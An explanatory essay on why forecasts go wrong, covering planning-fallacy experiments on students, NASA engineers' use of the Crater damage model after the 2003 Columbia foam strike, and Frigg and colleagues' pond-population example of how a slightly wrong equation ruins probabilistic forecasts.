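A project can be likely to run late even when each of its stages is likely to run on time. Suppose a project has five stages, one after another. Each has an 80 per cent chance of taking ten days and otherwise takes fifteen, whatever happens in the other stages. The planner imagines each stage taking ten days, its most likely duration, and predicts a total of 50 days. The chance that all five stages run on time is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

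The smooth path is still the most likely single path. Each of the five stages can run on time or late, which gives 32 possible paths, and the next most likely are those with only one late stage, at about 8 per cent each. A planner is right to think that any one of the delayed paths probably won't happen, but together the 31 have a 67 per cent chance, and they bring the project's average length to 55 days. Kahneman and Tversky described this pattern when they wrote that the heuristic favors events with one plausible scenario over events that can come about in many unlikely ways.

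Real delays are often connected, which changes how likely each finish time is. If one supplier served all five stages, the stages might all be on time or all be late. The project would then have an 80 per cent chance of taking 50 days and a 20 per cent chance of taking 75. The average would still be 55 days.

An estimated date that is too early can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose the planner wants the product as soon as possible and could buy it finished, with certain delivery in 53 days. She compares 53 days with her imagined 50 and builds it herself, which takes 55 on average. This is a value inversion, even though she was right about the most likely length of every stage. Choosing among many plans by their estimated dates adds another error, because the planner tends to pick the one with the most optimistic estimate.

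### What students expected and what they thought about

In their first study, Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis. They asked each student for three submission dates: a best guess, one if everything went as well as it possibly could, and one if everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

| Forecast | Average, in days | Students who finished by then |
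|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The theses actually took 55.5 days on average. This figure understates the delay because it leaves out four students who still had not finished two semesters later. The best guesses were much closer to the best-case forecasts than to the worst-case ones. Even the worst-case forecasts were a week too early on average, although a gap of that size could be due to chance.

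The forecasts were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77. A supervisor could have used the forecasts to predict who would finish first, but not when they would finish. Similarly, Model A underestimated every route to work by the same amount, so it still ranked the routes correctly.

Students seemed to believe their early forecasts, rather than giving them to make a good impression. In a second study, with 104 students and a mixture of schoolwork and other tasks, Buehler and colleagues told half the students that the purpose was to check the accuracy of their forecasts, and this made no difference. On average, the students felt 74 per cent certain of finishing their schoolwork on time, but they finished 37 per cent of it on time.

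In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. About 71 per cent of their thoughts were plans for the project, such as which day to start and whose computer to use. Another 3 per cent were about possible problems, and 7 per cent were about past experience, mostly with projects that had gone well.

The students could remember failures when asked. They blamed their own late projects on causes that independent raters judged more temporary and more specific to the occasion than the causes they gave for a friend's late projects. For example, someone who blames a lost weekend on visiting in-laws will expect a productive one once the in-laws have gone home. In a separate classroom survey, students reported that 68 per cent of their earlier projects had finished later than they expected.

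The planning fallacy differs from ordinary optimism because a planner can be realistic about their own record and still expect the next project to run on time. *Pragmatic Prospection* (Baumeister, Vohs and Oettingen, 2016) reviews a long line of research on ordinary optimism, in which people expect better than average outcomes for themselves in romance, education and health.

The recordings are good evidence of what people think about when they forecast, but weaker evidence that these thoughts cause the error. Students who mentioned the past were not detectably more accurate than the others, but so few mentioned it that the comparison was unlikely to detect a difference. *Backward planning*, a later paper on making such forecasts more realistic, reports that researchers have since found the bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

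### Imagining what could go wrong

If planners go wrong because they imagine only that things will go smoothly, imagining problems might help. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) reports five experiments that tested this.

In the first study, students wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic story of how they would complete an assignment. The worst-case stories contained nearly six problems on average, and the realistic ones about half a problem. The students then predicted when they would actually finish. The worst-case group predicted finishing 1.4 days before the deadline and the best-case group 1.5 days, a difference that chance could easily explain.

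In another experiment, students wrote both a best-case and a worst-case story, in either order. In the best-case stories they finished 3.0 days before the deadline, and in the worst-case stories 0.4 days before it. On average, the students forecast that they would finish 1.8 days before the deadline, but they actually finished 0.7 days before it. The order of the stories made no detectable difference to the forecasts, and students who wrote no stories were just as optimistic.

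Newby-Clark and colleagues tested whether people ignore pessimistic stories because they find them far-fetched. They asked 98 students to write about filing their tax returns, and told some of them to make a pessimistic story plausible and others to make it implausible. The plausible stories had no more effect on the writers' forecasts than the implausible ones. But tone strongly affected the predictions of 98 other students, who read the stories and predicted when the writers would file. They predicted 22 days before the deadline after reading an optimistic story and 6 days before it after reading a pessimistic one.

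The tax experiment is not strong evidence for Newby-Clark and colleagues' conclusion that people disregard pessimistic stories about their own projects because they want to finish early, though the conclusion may be right. The readers knew that each writer had followed instructions to be optimistic or pessimistic, so the tone of a story gave them almost no information about when its writer would file. Like the writers, they should have ignored it. Instead they took it seriously, and after a pessimistic story they predicted a date about a week too late.

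Planners may also dismiss a pessimistic story because it is in fact unlikely, rather than out of wishful thinking. In the five-stage project, the chance that only the third stage runs late is 8 per cent, so a planner who finds that story unlikely is correct. But planners can't learn from one such story how many others there are. This could explain why they don't change their forecast even after writing down a plausible story.

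Motives do seem to matter, however. Psychologists have found that people who expect a tax refund, or another reward for finishing quickly, make more optimistic forecasts. *The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier et al., 2008) gives an economic account based on incentives, in which the bias should grow with rewards for speed and shrink with rewards for accurate prediction. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wishful thinking played some part, but pointed out that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it. The two explanations are compatible, since a planner who hopes to finish early has less reason to look for the other 31 paths.

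### Forecasting from the record

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to look at how long similar projects took instead of simulating the new one. They distinguished an internal approach, which works from the details of the project, from an external one, which treats the project as one of many. These are now usually called the *inside view* and the *outside view*, and forecasting from the results of a class of similar projects is called *reference-class forecasting*. In the five-stage example, a planner with good records would see that such projects took 55 days on average and that only a third finished in 50, without needing to know which stage would cause trouble.

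*Planning Fallacy*, an essay on a website about rationality, recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring everything special about the new one. It says the resulting estimate will sound hideously long but should be accepted as true. The student experiments support this advice less than one might expect.

In their fourth study, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment due in one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they kept to that habit, and described how that might happen.

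| Group | Forecast, in days | Actual, in days | Finished by the forecast date | Average error in either direction, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% | 1.8 |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38.1% | 2.0 |
| Connected the past to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60.0% | 1.9 |

Just remembering past assignments did almost nothing. Connecting them to the new one removed the bias, but individual forecasts were no more accurate, because some were now too late instead of too early. The third group's exercise also involved imagining a slower course of events, so we can't tell from this study alone which part helped. Newby-Clark and colleagues later found that pessimistic stories don't change people's forecasts, so the connection to the past seems the more likely cause.

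A forecast based only on the students' memories would have been less accurate than their own guesses. They remembered usually finishing about 1.3 days before a deadline, which implies roughly 5.7 days for the one-week assignment and 12.7 for the two-week one. They had forecast 3.9 and 7.9 days, and took 4.3 and 9.1. Buehler and colleagues don't know why the students finished so much earlier than they remembered usually doing. In a fifth study, other students predicted completion times for the group that had only made a forecast, and their predictions were an average of 1.7 days too late.

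One possible reason is that an hour at a computer was the wrong kind of task to compare with the students' earlier assignments. Every project belongs to several classes, and their records can differ widely. Kahneman and Tversky describe a publisher predicting the sales of a novel, who could look at books by the same author, books on the same topic or hardcover novels in general. Books in a narrow class are more like the new novel than most books in a broad one, but there may be too few of them to include one that sold as the new novel will.

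The choice of past record used to correct a forecast can matter even among student assignments. The thesis students took 64 per cent longer than their best guesses. Schoolwork overran by 84 per cent in the second study and 18 per cent in the third. A student who expects a new assignment to take ten days would therefore correct the forecast to about eighteen days using the second study, or twelve using the third.

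Kahneman and Tversky didn't want forecasters to throw away what they knew about the case at hand. They proposed starting from the class average and moving part of the way towards the intuitive guess:

corrected forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive forecast − class average),

where ρ is the correlation between such guesses and the results. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its kind sell 4,000 on average, and ρ is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

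This formula corrects guesses that are too extreme, not guesses that are all too early. For a typical thesis student, with a guess of 33.9 days, a class average of 55.5 and a correlation of 0.77, it gives a forecast of about 39 days, still more than two weeks short. Kahneman and Tversky also suggested asking by what percentage similar projects had overrun, instead of how much the new one would cost, and that works better here. If thesis students generally take 64 per cent longer than they expect, a student who expects 20 days should plan for about 33. This correction uses the record to set the general level, and the students' own forecasts to predict who will take longer than whom.

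Kahneman and Tversky thought that a record offers some protection against completely unrealistic predictions but doesn't guarantee accurate ones, and they said that nobody had yet evaluated their procedures systematically. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by PMI, a professional body for project managers, reports that many projects in a large public and private sample still underperformed despite advances in project management.

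### Imagining the work

Simulating a project can help the planner do the work even if the predicted finish date is wrong. In research published in 1998 and 1999, Shelley Taylor, Lien Pham and colleagues had students prepare for an exam by imagining either the steps of studying (*process simulation*) or the good grade they hoped to get (*outcome simulation*). The students who imagined studying did better.

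This makes sense if the two exercises inform different decisions. A student who pictures an evening's study has to decide where to sit, which chapter to read and what to do about the phone, and can then act on those decisions. Picturing the grade doesn't require any of them. Imagining the steps can therefore help the student choose what to do tonight, even if they badly misjudge how many nights the work will take.

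Buehler and colleagues suggest that an optimistic date might also be useful by spurring people to finish sooner than they otherwise would. Their fourth study shows no sign of this. The group with realistic forecasts finished in 7.0 days and the group that forecast without help finished in 6.8, a difference that could easily be chance. The task required only an hour of work, though, and an early target would have more opportunity to affect a longer project.

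## The damage model used after the Columbia foam strike

In January 2003, engineers used a model to estimate the damage that a very large piece of debris had done to the space shuttle Columbia. The model predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the prediction because they knew that the model overstated the damage from small pieces. The main account is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), from the official inquiry into the loss of Columbia and its crew of seven.

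About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam came off the large fuel tank attached to the shuttle and hit the left wing. NASA engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. If the foam had made a hole in the wing, hot gas could enter it during the return to Earth and melt the aluminium structure inside. Heat-resistant tiles protected the shuttle's underside, and panels of a different heat-resistant material, reinforced carbon-carbon, protected the leading edge of the wing.

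### What depended on the answer

Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage. If the damage was minor, Columbia could come home as planned and technicians would replace some tiles. If it might be serious, mission managers could ask the military for pictures of the wing or send an astronaut outside to look.

The crew also had some chance of rescue. After the accident, NASA worked out at the Board's request that Columbia's supplies could have lasted until 15 February. Ground crews working around the clock could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready to launch by 10 February. A rescue would have required a flawless countdown, and managers would have had to know about the damage within the first week. NASA also considered a repair using scrap metal and a bag of frozen water, but rated it high risk.

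Coming home as planned was the best choice only if the foam had not broken through the heat shield. The team used a program called Crater to find out whether it had.

### What Crater calculated

Crater was a formula for how deep a piece of debris would go into a tile. It began in 1966 as an equation for the craters that tiny meteoroids make in spacecraft, and engineers adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. The Board prints it in a form equivalent to this:

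*p* = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d* × ρ₁^0.27 × (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) ÷ (*S*^(1/4) × ρ₂^(1/6))

*p* is the depth of the hole, and *L*, *d* and ρ₁ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. *V* is the debris's speed perpendicular to the tile, and *V*₀ is the perpendicular speed needed to break the tile's coating. *S* and ρ₂ are the tile's compressive strength and density. The constant 0.0195 came from fitting the formula to experiments.

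The formula implies that a piece twice as large in every direction makes a hole twice as deep, if nothing else changes, because doubling *L* and *d* leaves *L*/*d* the same and doubles the separate factor *d*. A piece of the same shape with 400 times the volume is about 7.4 times as large in each direction, so its hole should be about 7.4 times as deep.

The angle of the strike also matters a great deal, because it determines how much of the speed is directed into the tile. One of the team's slides gave *V*₀ as about 200 feet per second for a 3-cubic-inch piece. A piece moving at 750 feet per second and hitting at 15 degrees has only 194 feet per second directed into the tile, so it doesn't break the coating. At 18 degrees it has 232, and at 20 degrees 257. With these speeds, the formula gives a hole nearly 50% deeper at 20 degrees than at 18. The engineers first estimated only that the angle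 was less than 20 degrees.

Crater left out several things that could affect the damage. It treated the tile as the same all the way through, although the bottom layer was denser and much stronger. It had no term for the spin of the debris, which can increase the speed of impact. The experiments behind it used single tiles, while the shuttle's tiles were installed in groups.

### A piece hundreds of times too large

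The largest pieces in those experiments were 3 cubic inches. Nobody had tested larger ones, because nobody believed larger debris could hit the shuttle. The team's largest estimate for Columbia's foam was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times as large as the largest test piece. The Board later put the foam at about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large. The table uses the Board's figures.

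| | Range covered by tests | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density of the foam | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second |

Volume is not one of Crater's inputs. Someone who checked the foam's measurements against the formula's limits one at a time would have found the shape, density and speed within range and only the diameter outside it, by a factor of three. With only one measurement out of range, the calculation may have looked more reasonable than it was.

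A Boeing engineer ran Crater over the weekend of 18 and 19 January. The engineer had formal training but had used the program only twice before, and had reservations about using it for this piece of foam. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry.

### Discounting the alarm

The team did not accept this result. They pointed out that Crater had predicted deeper holes than the small test pieces made, and that it ignored the strong bottom layer of the tile. They concluded that the foam would have stopped at that layer.

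Short summaries can easily omit this step. The Board itself writes in one place that NASA used Crater to determine that the strike was not a threat, which sounds as if the program had predicted little damage. Nextgov's *Board blasts shuttle analysis* (2003), a news report on the inquiry's findings, does mention that the engineers discounted Crater's prediction. The reassurance came from this correction, and the engineers had no more evidence for the correction at this size than for the formula.

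Suppose, for example, with invented numbers, that Crater predicted twice the true depth for the largest test pieces. If true depth grows in proportion to size, as the formula assumes, Crater would also predict twice the true depth for Columbia's foam, and halving its prediction would correct the error. But suppose true depth grows with size to the power of 1.5. For a piece 7.4 times as large in each direction, Crater's prediction rises by a factor of 7.4 and the true depth by a factor of 20. Crater would then predict only about three quarters of the true depth, and halving its prediction would make the error worse.

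Engineers called Crater "conservative", meaning that it tended to predict too much damage, but they had seen it do so only for small debris. The Board says that Crater's precision was unknown outside those limits. This bias could also have been larger for big pieces than for small ones, in which case the engineers should have discounted the prediction even more, but tests on small pieces give little evidence either way.

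The strong bottom layer gave the team a better reason to expect a shallower hole, because it was a real feature of the tile that Crater didn't include. But the team had no test or calculation to show that the layer would stop a piece this large. The team also used the corrected depth in its next calculations. In one, the engineers assumed a gouge about 7 inches wide and 30 inches long that ended at the strong layer, calculated how hot the structure below would get, and found no burn-through. The thermal calculation may well have been sound, but it couldn't show whether the foam had stopped where they assumed.

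Crater's error came from using the model far outside the range of its tests. The error did not build up over simulated steps, because Crater made its prediction in a single calculation.

### Why the tiles would probably have survived

The engineers' conclusion about the tiles was roughly right. Investigators later fired foam at a tile-covered landing-gear door and saw insignificant damage at angles below 20 degrees. Foam hitting the door on Columbia would have arrived at only about 5 degrees. At that angle, foam traveling at 750 feet per second moves into the tile at about 65 feet per second, far below the 200 feet per second that a 3-cubic-inch piece needs to break the coating.

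The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), an appendix by James Walker of the Southwest Research Institute, gives a physical explanation. Walker measured how foam and tile behave when crushed and used the results to model the impact on a computer. The pressure on the tile depends on the foam's speed at right angles to the tile's surface, and damage begins when that pressure exceeds the tile's crushing strength, about 50 pounds per square inch. In his calculations, a one-inch cube of foam moving at 700 feet per second did no damage at 15 degrees but left a crater at 23 degrees. The model agreed with 1999 tests of one-inch cubes and with the full-scale tests on the landing-gear door.

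So the conditions under which damage begins carried over from small pieces to large ones. But this doesn't justify how the team corrected Crater in January, because the team was correcting the predicted depth of a hole, and the full-scale tests came only after the accident. The tiles would have survived, but that didn't help the crew, because the foam had hit the leading edge.

### The leading edge

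The team assessed the carbon panels with a different formula, similar to Crater. Engineers had developed this formula to help designers decide how thick the panels should be, and had checked it in 1984 by firing ice at the panel material. At the time, they considered ice the only realistic threat. The formula predicted that debris striking at more than 15 degrees would break through a panel.

Other engineers had calculated where the foam might have gone and identified fifteen possible impacts. Twelve were on tiles and only one was on the leading edge, at 21 degrees. That angle was above the 15-degree limit, so the second formula had also given a warning. The team discounted the warning because foam is less dense than ice, and judged that foam would not break through at angles up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

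The foam's lower density was a reason to expect less damage than ice would cause, but the team had no measurement of how much less. The lower density also had to offset the steeper impact, since going from 15 to 21 degrees increases the speed directed into the panel by about 38 per cent. The foam was also far larger than the ice used in the tests. The Board gives the test cylinders as 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, so each would have weighed about 34 grams. It estimates that the foam weighed 1.67 pounds, or about 760 grams, which is over twenty times as much.

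Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February. Heat damage and slag on the wreckage, together with data from an onboard recorder, pointed to a hole in the eighth panel of the left wing. Many at NASA still doubted that foam could break such a panel, and the Board had investigators test it at full scale.

Investigators first fired foam at panel 6 from the shuttle Discovery, which developed a 5.5-inch crack. The crack alone would probably not have let in enough hot gas to cause serious damage. In July 2003, they fired a 1.67-pound block at panel 8 from Atlantis, which had flown on 26 missions. The block hit at 777 feet per second and an angle of 25.1 degrees, and made a hole about 16 by 17 inches.

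The test angle was steeper than the 21 degrees the team had considered, partly because the investigators added three degrees to allow for the foam's spin. At the steeper angle, the block's speed perpendicular to the panel was about 18 per cent higher than it would have been at 21 degrees, so the test doesn't by itself prove that the team's judgment about 21 degrees was wrong. But it showed that a foam strike like Columbia's could make a hole large enough to destroy the shuttle, and the wreckage showed where the hole in Columbia had been.

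The Board concluded in finding F3.8-6 that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for evaluating debris damage to the heat shield before launch, in orbit or afterwards. It recommended new models based on the physics of impacts, with damage thresholds that would trigger an inspection or repair. More general programs for simulating impacts existed in January, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them for this use because checking them against experiments would have taken time. NASA continued to rely on Crater even after the accident, and one of its working groups wanted to use the new tests to validate the model.

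### The model and the organisation

The Board held that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. The timing supports this. Managers told one another on 17 January, before anyone had run Crater, that the strike posed no safety problem. On 22 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, stopped efforts to get pictures from the military. A better model might have changed the Debris Assessment Team's results, but the team did not present them until 24 January, after managers had already acted.

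The organisation also made it hard for the engineers to improve their analysis. They wanted pictures because they didn't know where the foam had hit. They believed they had to show a "mandatory" need for them, which they couldn't do without knowing more about the damage. The Board describes this as a reversal of the usual burden of proof, since the engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe rather than that it was safe.

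Past flights added to the managers' confidence. Calvin Schomburg, an engineer they regarded as a tile expert, wrote on 22 January that foam of this size had hit the shuttle two or three times before and had left gouges about an inch deep. He expected the same this time. This was an outside view of the kind that Kahneman and Tversky recommended for late projects, but the earlier strikes he described had damaged tiles, so they gave little information about what would happen to a carbon panel.

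The organisation explains only part of what happened. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who helped lead the team, had pressed for pictures and drafted an unsent email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". But by 26 January he had reviewed the final calculation for the landing-gear door, based on Crater, and accepted that there was no danger to the flight. Other structural engineers agreed the next day, although most still wanted pictures. If the managers had listened carefully to the team, they would have heard that there were large uncertainties but that the analysis showed no danger.

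The organisational explanation therefore accounts better for why nobody photographed the wing, and the modelling explanation for how worried engineers came to agree that Columbia could land safely. The two are connected, because Boeing had just moved responsibility for Crater from California to Houston, and this was the first mission that the experienced California group did not work on directly. The Board thought those engineers might have warned against using Crater so far outside its limits.

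### What the engineers could have noticed in January

The engineers could see before the later tests that the evidence was weak. They wrote on their slide that the foam's volume was 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 for the test pieces, and that the flight condition was well outside the test data. But this came at the bottom, under a title about the model's conservatism. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, suggested after the accident that the title should have described the models as irrelevant. In the managers' meeting on 24 January, the official who summarised the work mentioned uncertainty about the foam's size, angle and location, but not that the model had never been tested on anything so large.

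The team could also have checked how much its conclusion depended on the correction by repeating the thermal calculation with the depth that Crater originally gave. That depth left the aluminium exposed, so the result would presumably have changed from safe to unsafe. This would have shown engineers that the decision depended on a correction nobody had tested at that size.

Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* includes the stronger finding that the information available during the mission was adequate to determine what the foam had done to both the tiles and the panels. This seems too strong, at least for the engineers who had to assess the damage. The same list includes the finding that NASA's tools were inadequate, and investigators needed months of modelling and testing to settle the question. The engineers could still have known in January that they did not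 have a reliable answer.

If the team had thought its correction was 90 per cent likely to be right, the remaining 10 per cent chance of a hole would have been a strong reason to interrupt some experiments and turn the shuttle so that a camera could see the wing. But pictures are only worth taking if they could change what someone does next. According to notes the Board obtained, Ham said that even if they saw something, they couldn't do anything about it. It was only after the accident that NASA worked out how Atlantis might have reached the crew.

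## Betting with a slightly wrong equation

Unlike Crater, most simulations run in steps, each starting from the result of the last. In some systems, a very small error in the equation can then ruin a forecast within weeks. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) give an example where the agent has almost every advantage except the right equation.

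In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the state of everything in nature and all the forces acting on it, and can calculate the entire future from them. Philosophers call it Laplace's Demon. Frigg and colleagues give the Demon two apprentices who can calculate as fast as he can. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equation but can't measure the starting state exactly. The Freshman Apprentice has the same measurements but a slightly wrong equation. He believes that a model close enough to the truth will give predictions close enough to be useful.

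### Two equations for one pond

The Demon asks the apprentices to predict the number of fish in a pond from week to week. They measure it by *r*, the density of fish divided by the highest density the pond can hold, so *r* is always between 0 and 1. The Freshman uses a well-known equation called the logistic map:

next week's *r* = 4*r*(1 − *r*).

The fish really follow a slightly different equation:

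next week's *r* = (1 − ε) × 4*r*(1 − *r*) + ε × (16/5) × *r*(1 − 2*r*² + *r*³),

where ε is a small number, which Frigg and colleagues set at 0.1. With that value, and with *L* standing for the Freshman's prediction 4*r*(1 − *r*), the true equation simplifies to

next week's *r* = *L* − 0.02 × *L*(1 − *L*).

*L*(1 − *L*) is at most 0.25, so the Freshman's prediction for the coming week is off by at most 0.005, or half a per cent of what the pond can hold. In the table, both equations start at 0.3.

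| Week | Freshman's model | True equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.097 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 7 | 0.872 | 0.903 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 9 | 0.989 | 0.903 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |
| 11 | 0.166 | 0.905 |
| 12 | 0.554 | 0.339 |

For five weeks the two columns are never more than 0.01 apart. By week 10 the model has the pond almost empty when it is a third full. (The true population seems to settle into a two-week cycle near the end, but that is an accident of starting at 0.3 and won't last.)

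The model makes a small new error every week, and the equation also magnifies earlier ones. A small difference between two values of *r* can grow almost fourfold in a week when the pond is nearly empty or nearly full. It shrinks when *r* is close to 0.5, but on average it roughly doubles each week. How far ahead an agent can safely plan therefore depends on both the size of the initial errors and how fast the system magnifies them.

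Suppose a warden will pay to restock the pond if *r* is going to be below 0.1 in week 10. The model predicts 0.043, so restocking looks better than waiting. But *r* will actually be 0.347, so the warden should wait and save the money. This value inversion comes from an equation that is almost exactly right about any single week.

### Error in the starting point

A small error in the starting point can do similar damage even when the equation is perfect. *Bounded Responsibility and Bounded Ethics of Science and Technology* recounts how the meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this when he re-ran part of a weather simulation. He typed in numbers from a printout that gave three decimal places, but the computer had been calculating with six. A value of 0.506127 became 0.506, and the second run differed significantly from the first. This sensitivity to the starting point is called the *butterfly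 effect*.

Forecasters can allow for measurement error by simulating many starting points that fit their measurements. If the equation is right, the share of these points that end up in a region is a sound estimate of the probability of ending up there. Both the Senior Apprentice and the Freshman forecast this way.

Suppose the apprentices know only that *r* starts between 0.2999 and 0.3001. Over the first eight weeks, every path that starts in that range stays between the paths that start at its two ends, so following those two paths is enough to show where the whole range goes.

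| Week | Freshman's range | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.537 to 0.538 | 0.539 to 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 to 0.023 | 0.025 to 0.026 |
| 6 | 0.314 to 0.327 | 0.339 to 0.352 |
| 8 | 0.420 to 0.475 | 0.319 to 0.372 |

The Senior Apprentice's range is the true one. It becomes about 270 times wider in eight weeks because of the butterfly effect, but it always contains the real population. The Freshman's range widens by about as much but ends up in the wrong place. If asked how likely *r* is to be below 0.4 in week 8, the Senior will correctly say that it is certain, and the Freshman will say that it is impossible.

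Frigg and colleagues did this with a cloud of 1,024 points and divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 32 equal bins. The two apprentices' clouds overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, and Frigg and colleagues call the Freshman's predictions at that point "worse than useless". The table for a single start at 0.3 already assumed that he knew the exact starting point, so knowing it doesn't fix his predictions.

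In the *hawkmoth effect*, a small error in a model's structure makes its predictions useless. Erica Thompson introduced the term by analogy with the butterfly effect. A cloud of starting points represents uncertainty about the measurement, but gives no information about how wrong the equation might be.

A lucky starting value could have saved the Freshman. If he starts his model at 0.2996 instead of 0.3, it stays within 0.007 of the true population for all eight weeks. A cloud of starting values five times as wide, from 0.2995 to 0.3005, would have included that path and given him a vague but correct forecast of 0.31 to 0.59 for week 8. But his measurements gave him no reason to make the cloud that wide. To choose the right width, he would have needed to know the size of the error in his equation.

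He could at least have found out after one week that something was wrong, because his cloud predicts a value between 0.8398 and 0.8402 and the true value is 0.8373, far below that range. Box's advice to look for patterns in a model's errors would have helped him. With a single variable, he could plot each week's population against the next week's and draw a better curve. Someone modelling the atmosphere, with its vast number of variables, has no such easy way to find the missing term.

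### The Pond Casino

The Freshman's probabilities still look close to the true ones after four weeks, so he opens a casino that takes bets on which of the 32 bins the population will be in four weeks later. For each £1 staked, he pays the reciprocal of his probability, so a bin he gives a one in ten chance pays £10. If his probabilities were right, neither he nor the customers would gain on average.

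Nine gamblers enter with £1,000 each. The first bets on events to which the Freshman gives a probability above 1/2, the second on those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down to the ninth, who bets on those at or below 1/256. Each gambler stakes a tenth of their current wealth in every round. They know no more about the pond than the Freshman does, and they choose their bets based only on his odds.

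After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had multiplied their money at least tenfold and the other two had gone broke. Frigg and colleagues repeated the game from 2,048 randomly chosen starting clouds, giving the casino £1,000,000 each time. In most runs the casino went bankrupt within a few rounds, and in the longest it failed after 40.

Small errors are so expensive because the Freshman loses more when he underestimates a probability than he gains when he overestimates one by the same factor. The average return on a £1 bet is the true probability divided by his. If he gives a bin a 1 in 200 chance when the true chance is 1 in 20, gamblers get back £10 on average for each £1 they stake, so he loses £9. If he makes the opposite mistake, they get back 10p and he gains only 90p. An insurer who uses a model to price cover for a rare disaster faces the same imbalance.

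Frigg and colleagues suggest that the Freshman could stay in business by refusing to offer long odds. When he treated every probability below 0.05 as 0.05, which capped the payout at £20 for £1, only two gamblers still made money. With a minimum of 0.1 only one did, and with 0.2 none did. These numbers are no longer probabilities, since the figures for an event and its opposite can add up to more than one. Frigg and colleagues leave open how an agent should make decisions with them. The right cap also depends on how wrong the model is, which the Freshman discovers only by losing money.

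A forecaster could instead spread his bets over many equations, weighting each by how likely it is to be true. Frigg and colleagues doubt that this can work, because nobody knows how to define the set of all possible models or assign probabilities across it. The true equation may also not be among those he can try.

### Whether the pond is typical

Frigg and colleagues tested whether their original starting point was just unlucky by comparing the two apprentices' eight-week forecasts from 2,048 random starts. They used relative entropy, a standard measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities match and could reach about 10.4 in this experiment. Their original example scored 8.23. Almost half of the new pairs scored 7 or more, and the Freshman's probabilities were in line with the Senior's in only about a quarter. So the failure is common in this pond, although it doesn't happen every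 time, and the Freshman can't tell his good forecasts from his bad ones.

But all of these tests used the same two equations, so they can't show how often other systems behave like this. Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, interpret the fish example as part of a general argument against a broad range of mathematical models, presumably including those used in climate science, and dispute that the argument applies so broadly. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that an error in the equation sometimes ruins a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, but argue that the mathematics Frigg and colleagues rely on doesn't show how common this is.

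That mathematics concerns *structural stability*. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if no small change to its equation alters the overall pattern of its paths. Almost any system that changes continuously in two dimensions is structurally stable or very close to one that is. In 1966 Stephen Smale proved that this doesn't hold in general, because some systems have no structurally stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues concluded that forecasters should assume their models are unstable until they can show otherwise. They called the step from instability to bad probabilities a plausible assumption that, as far as they knew, nobody had proved.

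The critics are right that Smale's theorem doesn't show that most systems are structurally unstable. Lam (2021), whose review of the dispute, *Climate modelling and structural stability*, is fairly sympathetic to Frigg and colleagues, agrees that the theorem leaves room for whole classes of stable climate models. The critics are also right that structural stability concerns the pattern of the paths, while a forecaster needs to know how far apart two paths will be on a given date. For a chaotic system, one can say how fast nearby starting points separate. Nabergall and colleagues point out that a lack of structural stability gives no comparable rate for nearby equations, so the forecast might fail next week or in ten thousand years.

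The pond example shows that the two questions are separate. Its two equations have the same overall pattern in the mathematical sense, meaning that every path under the true equation has a counterpart under the Freshman's that passes through the same regions in the same order. This is why the path from 0.2996 stays so close to the true one. But the counterpart starts from a slightly different value, and the Freshman starts from the measured one, so he would go bankrupt even if he had proved that the two equations were equivalent in this way.

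Lam defends the original argument, replying that a difference in pattern can matter even without a measure of its speed. For example, if the real climate can settle into a state that the model lacks, a decision based on the model could go badly wrong. This seems right, but it shows only that such errors are possible. Lam accepts that it is extremely difficult to say what a lack of stability implies for any particular climate model, and which time scales it affects.

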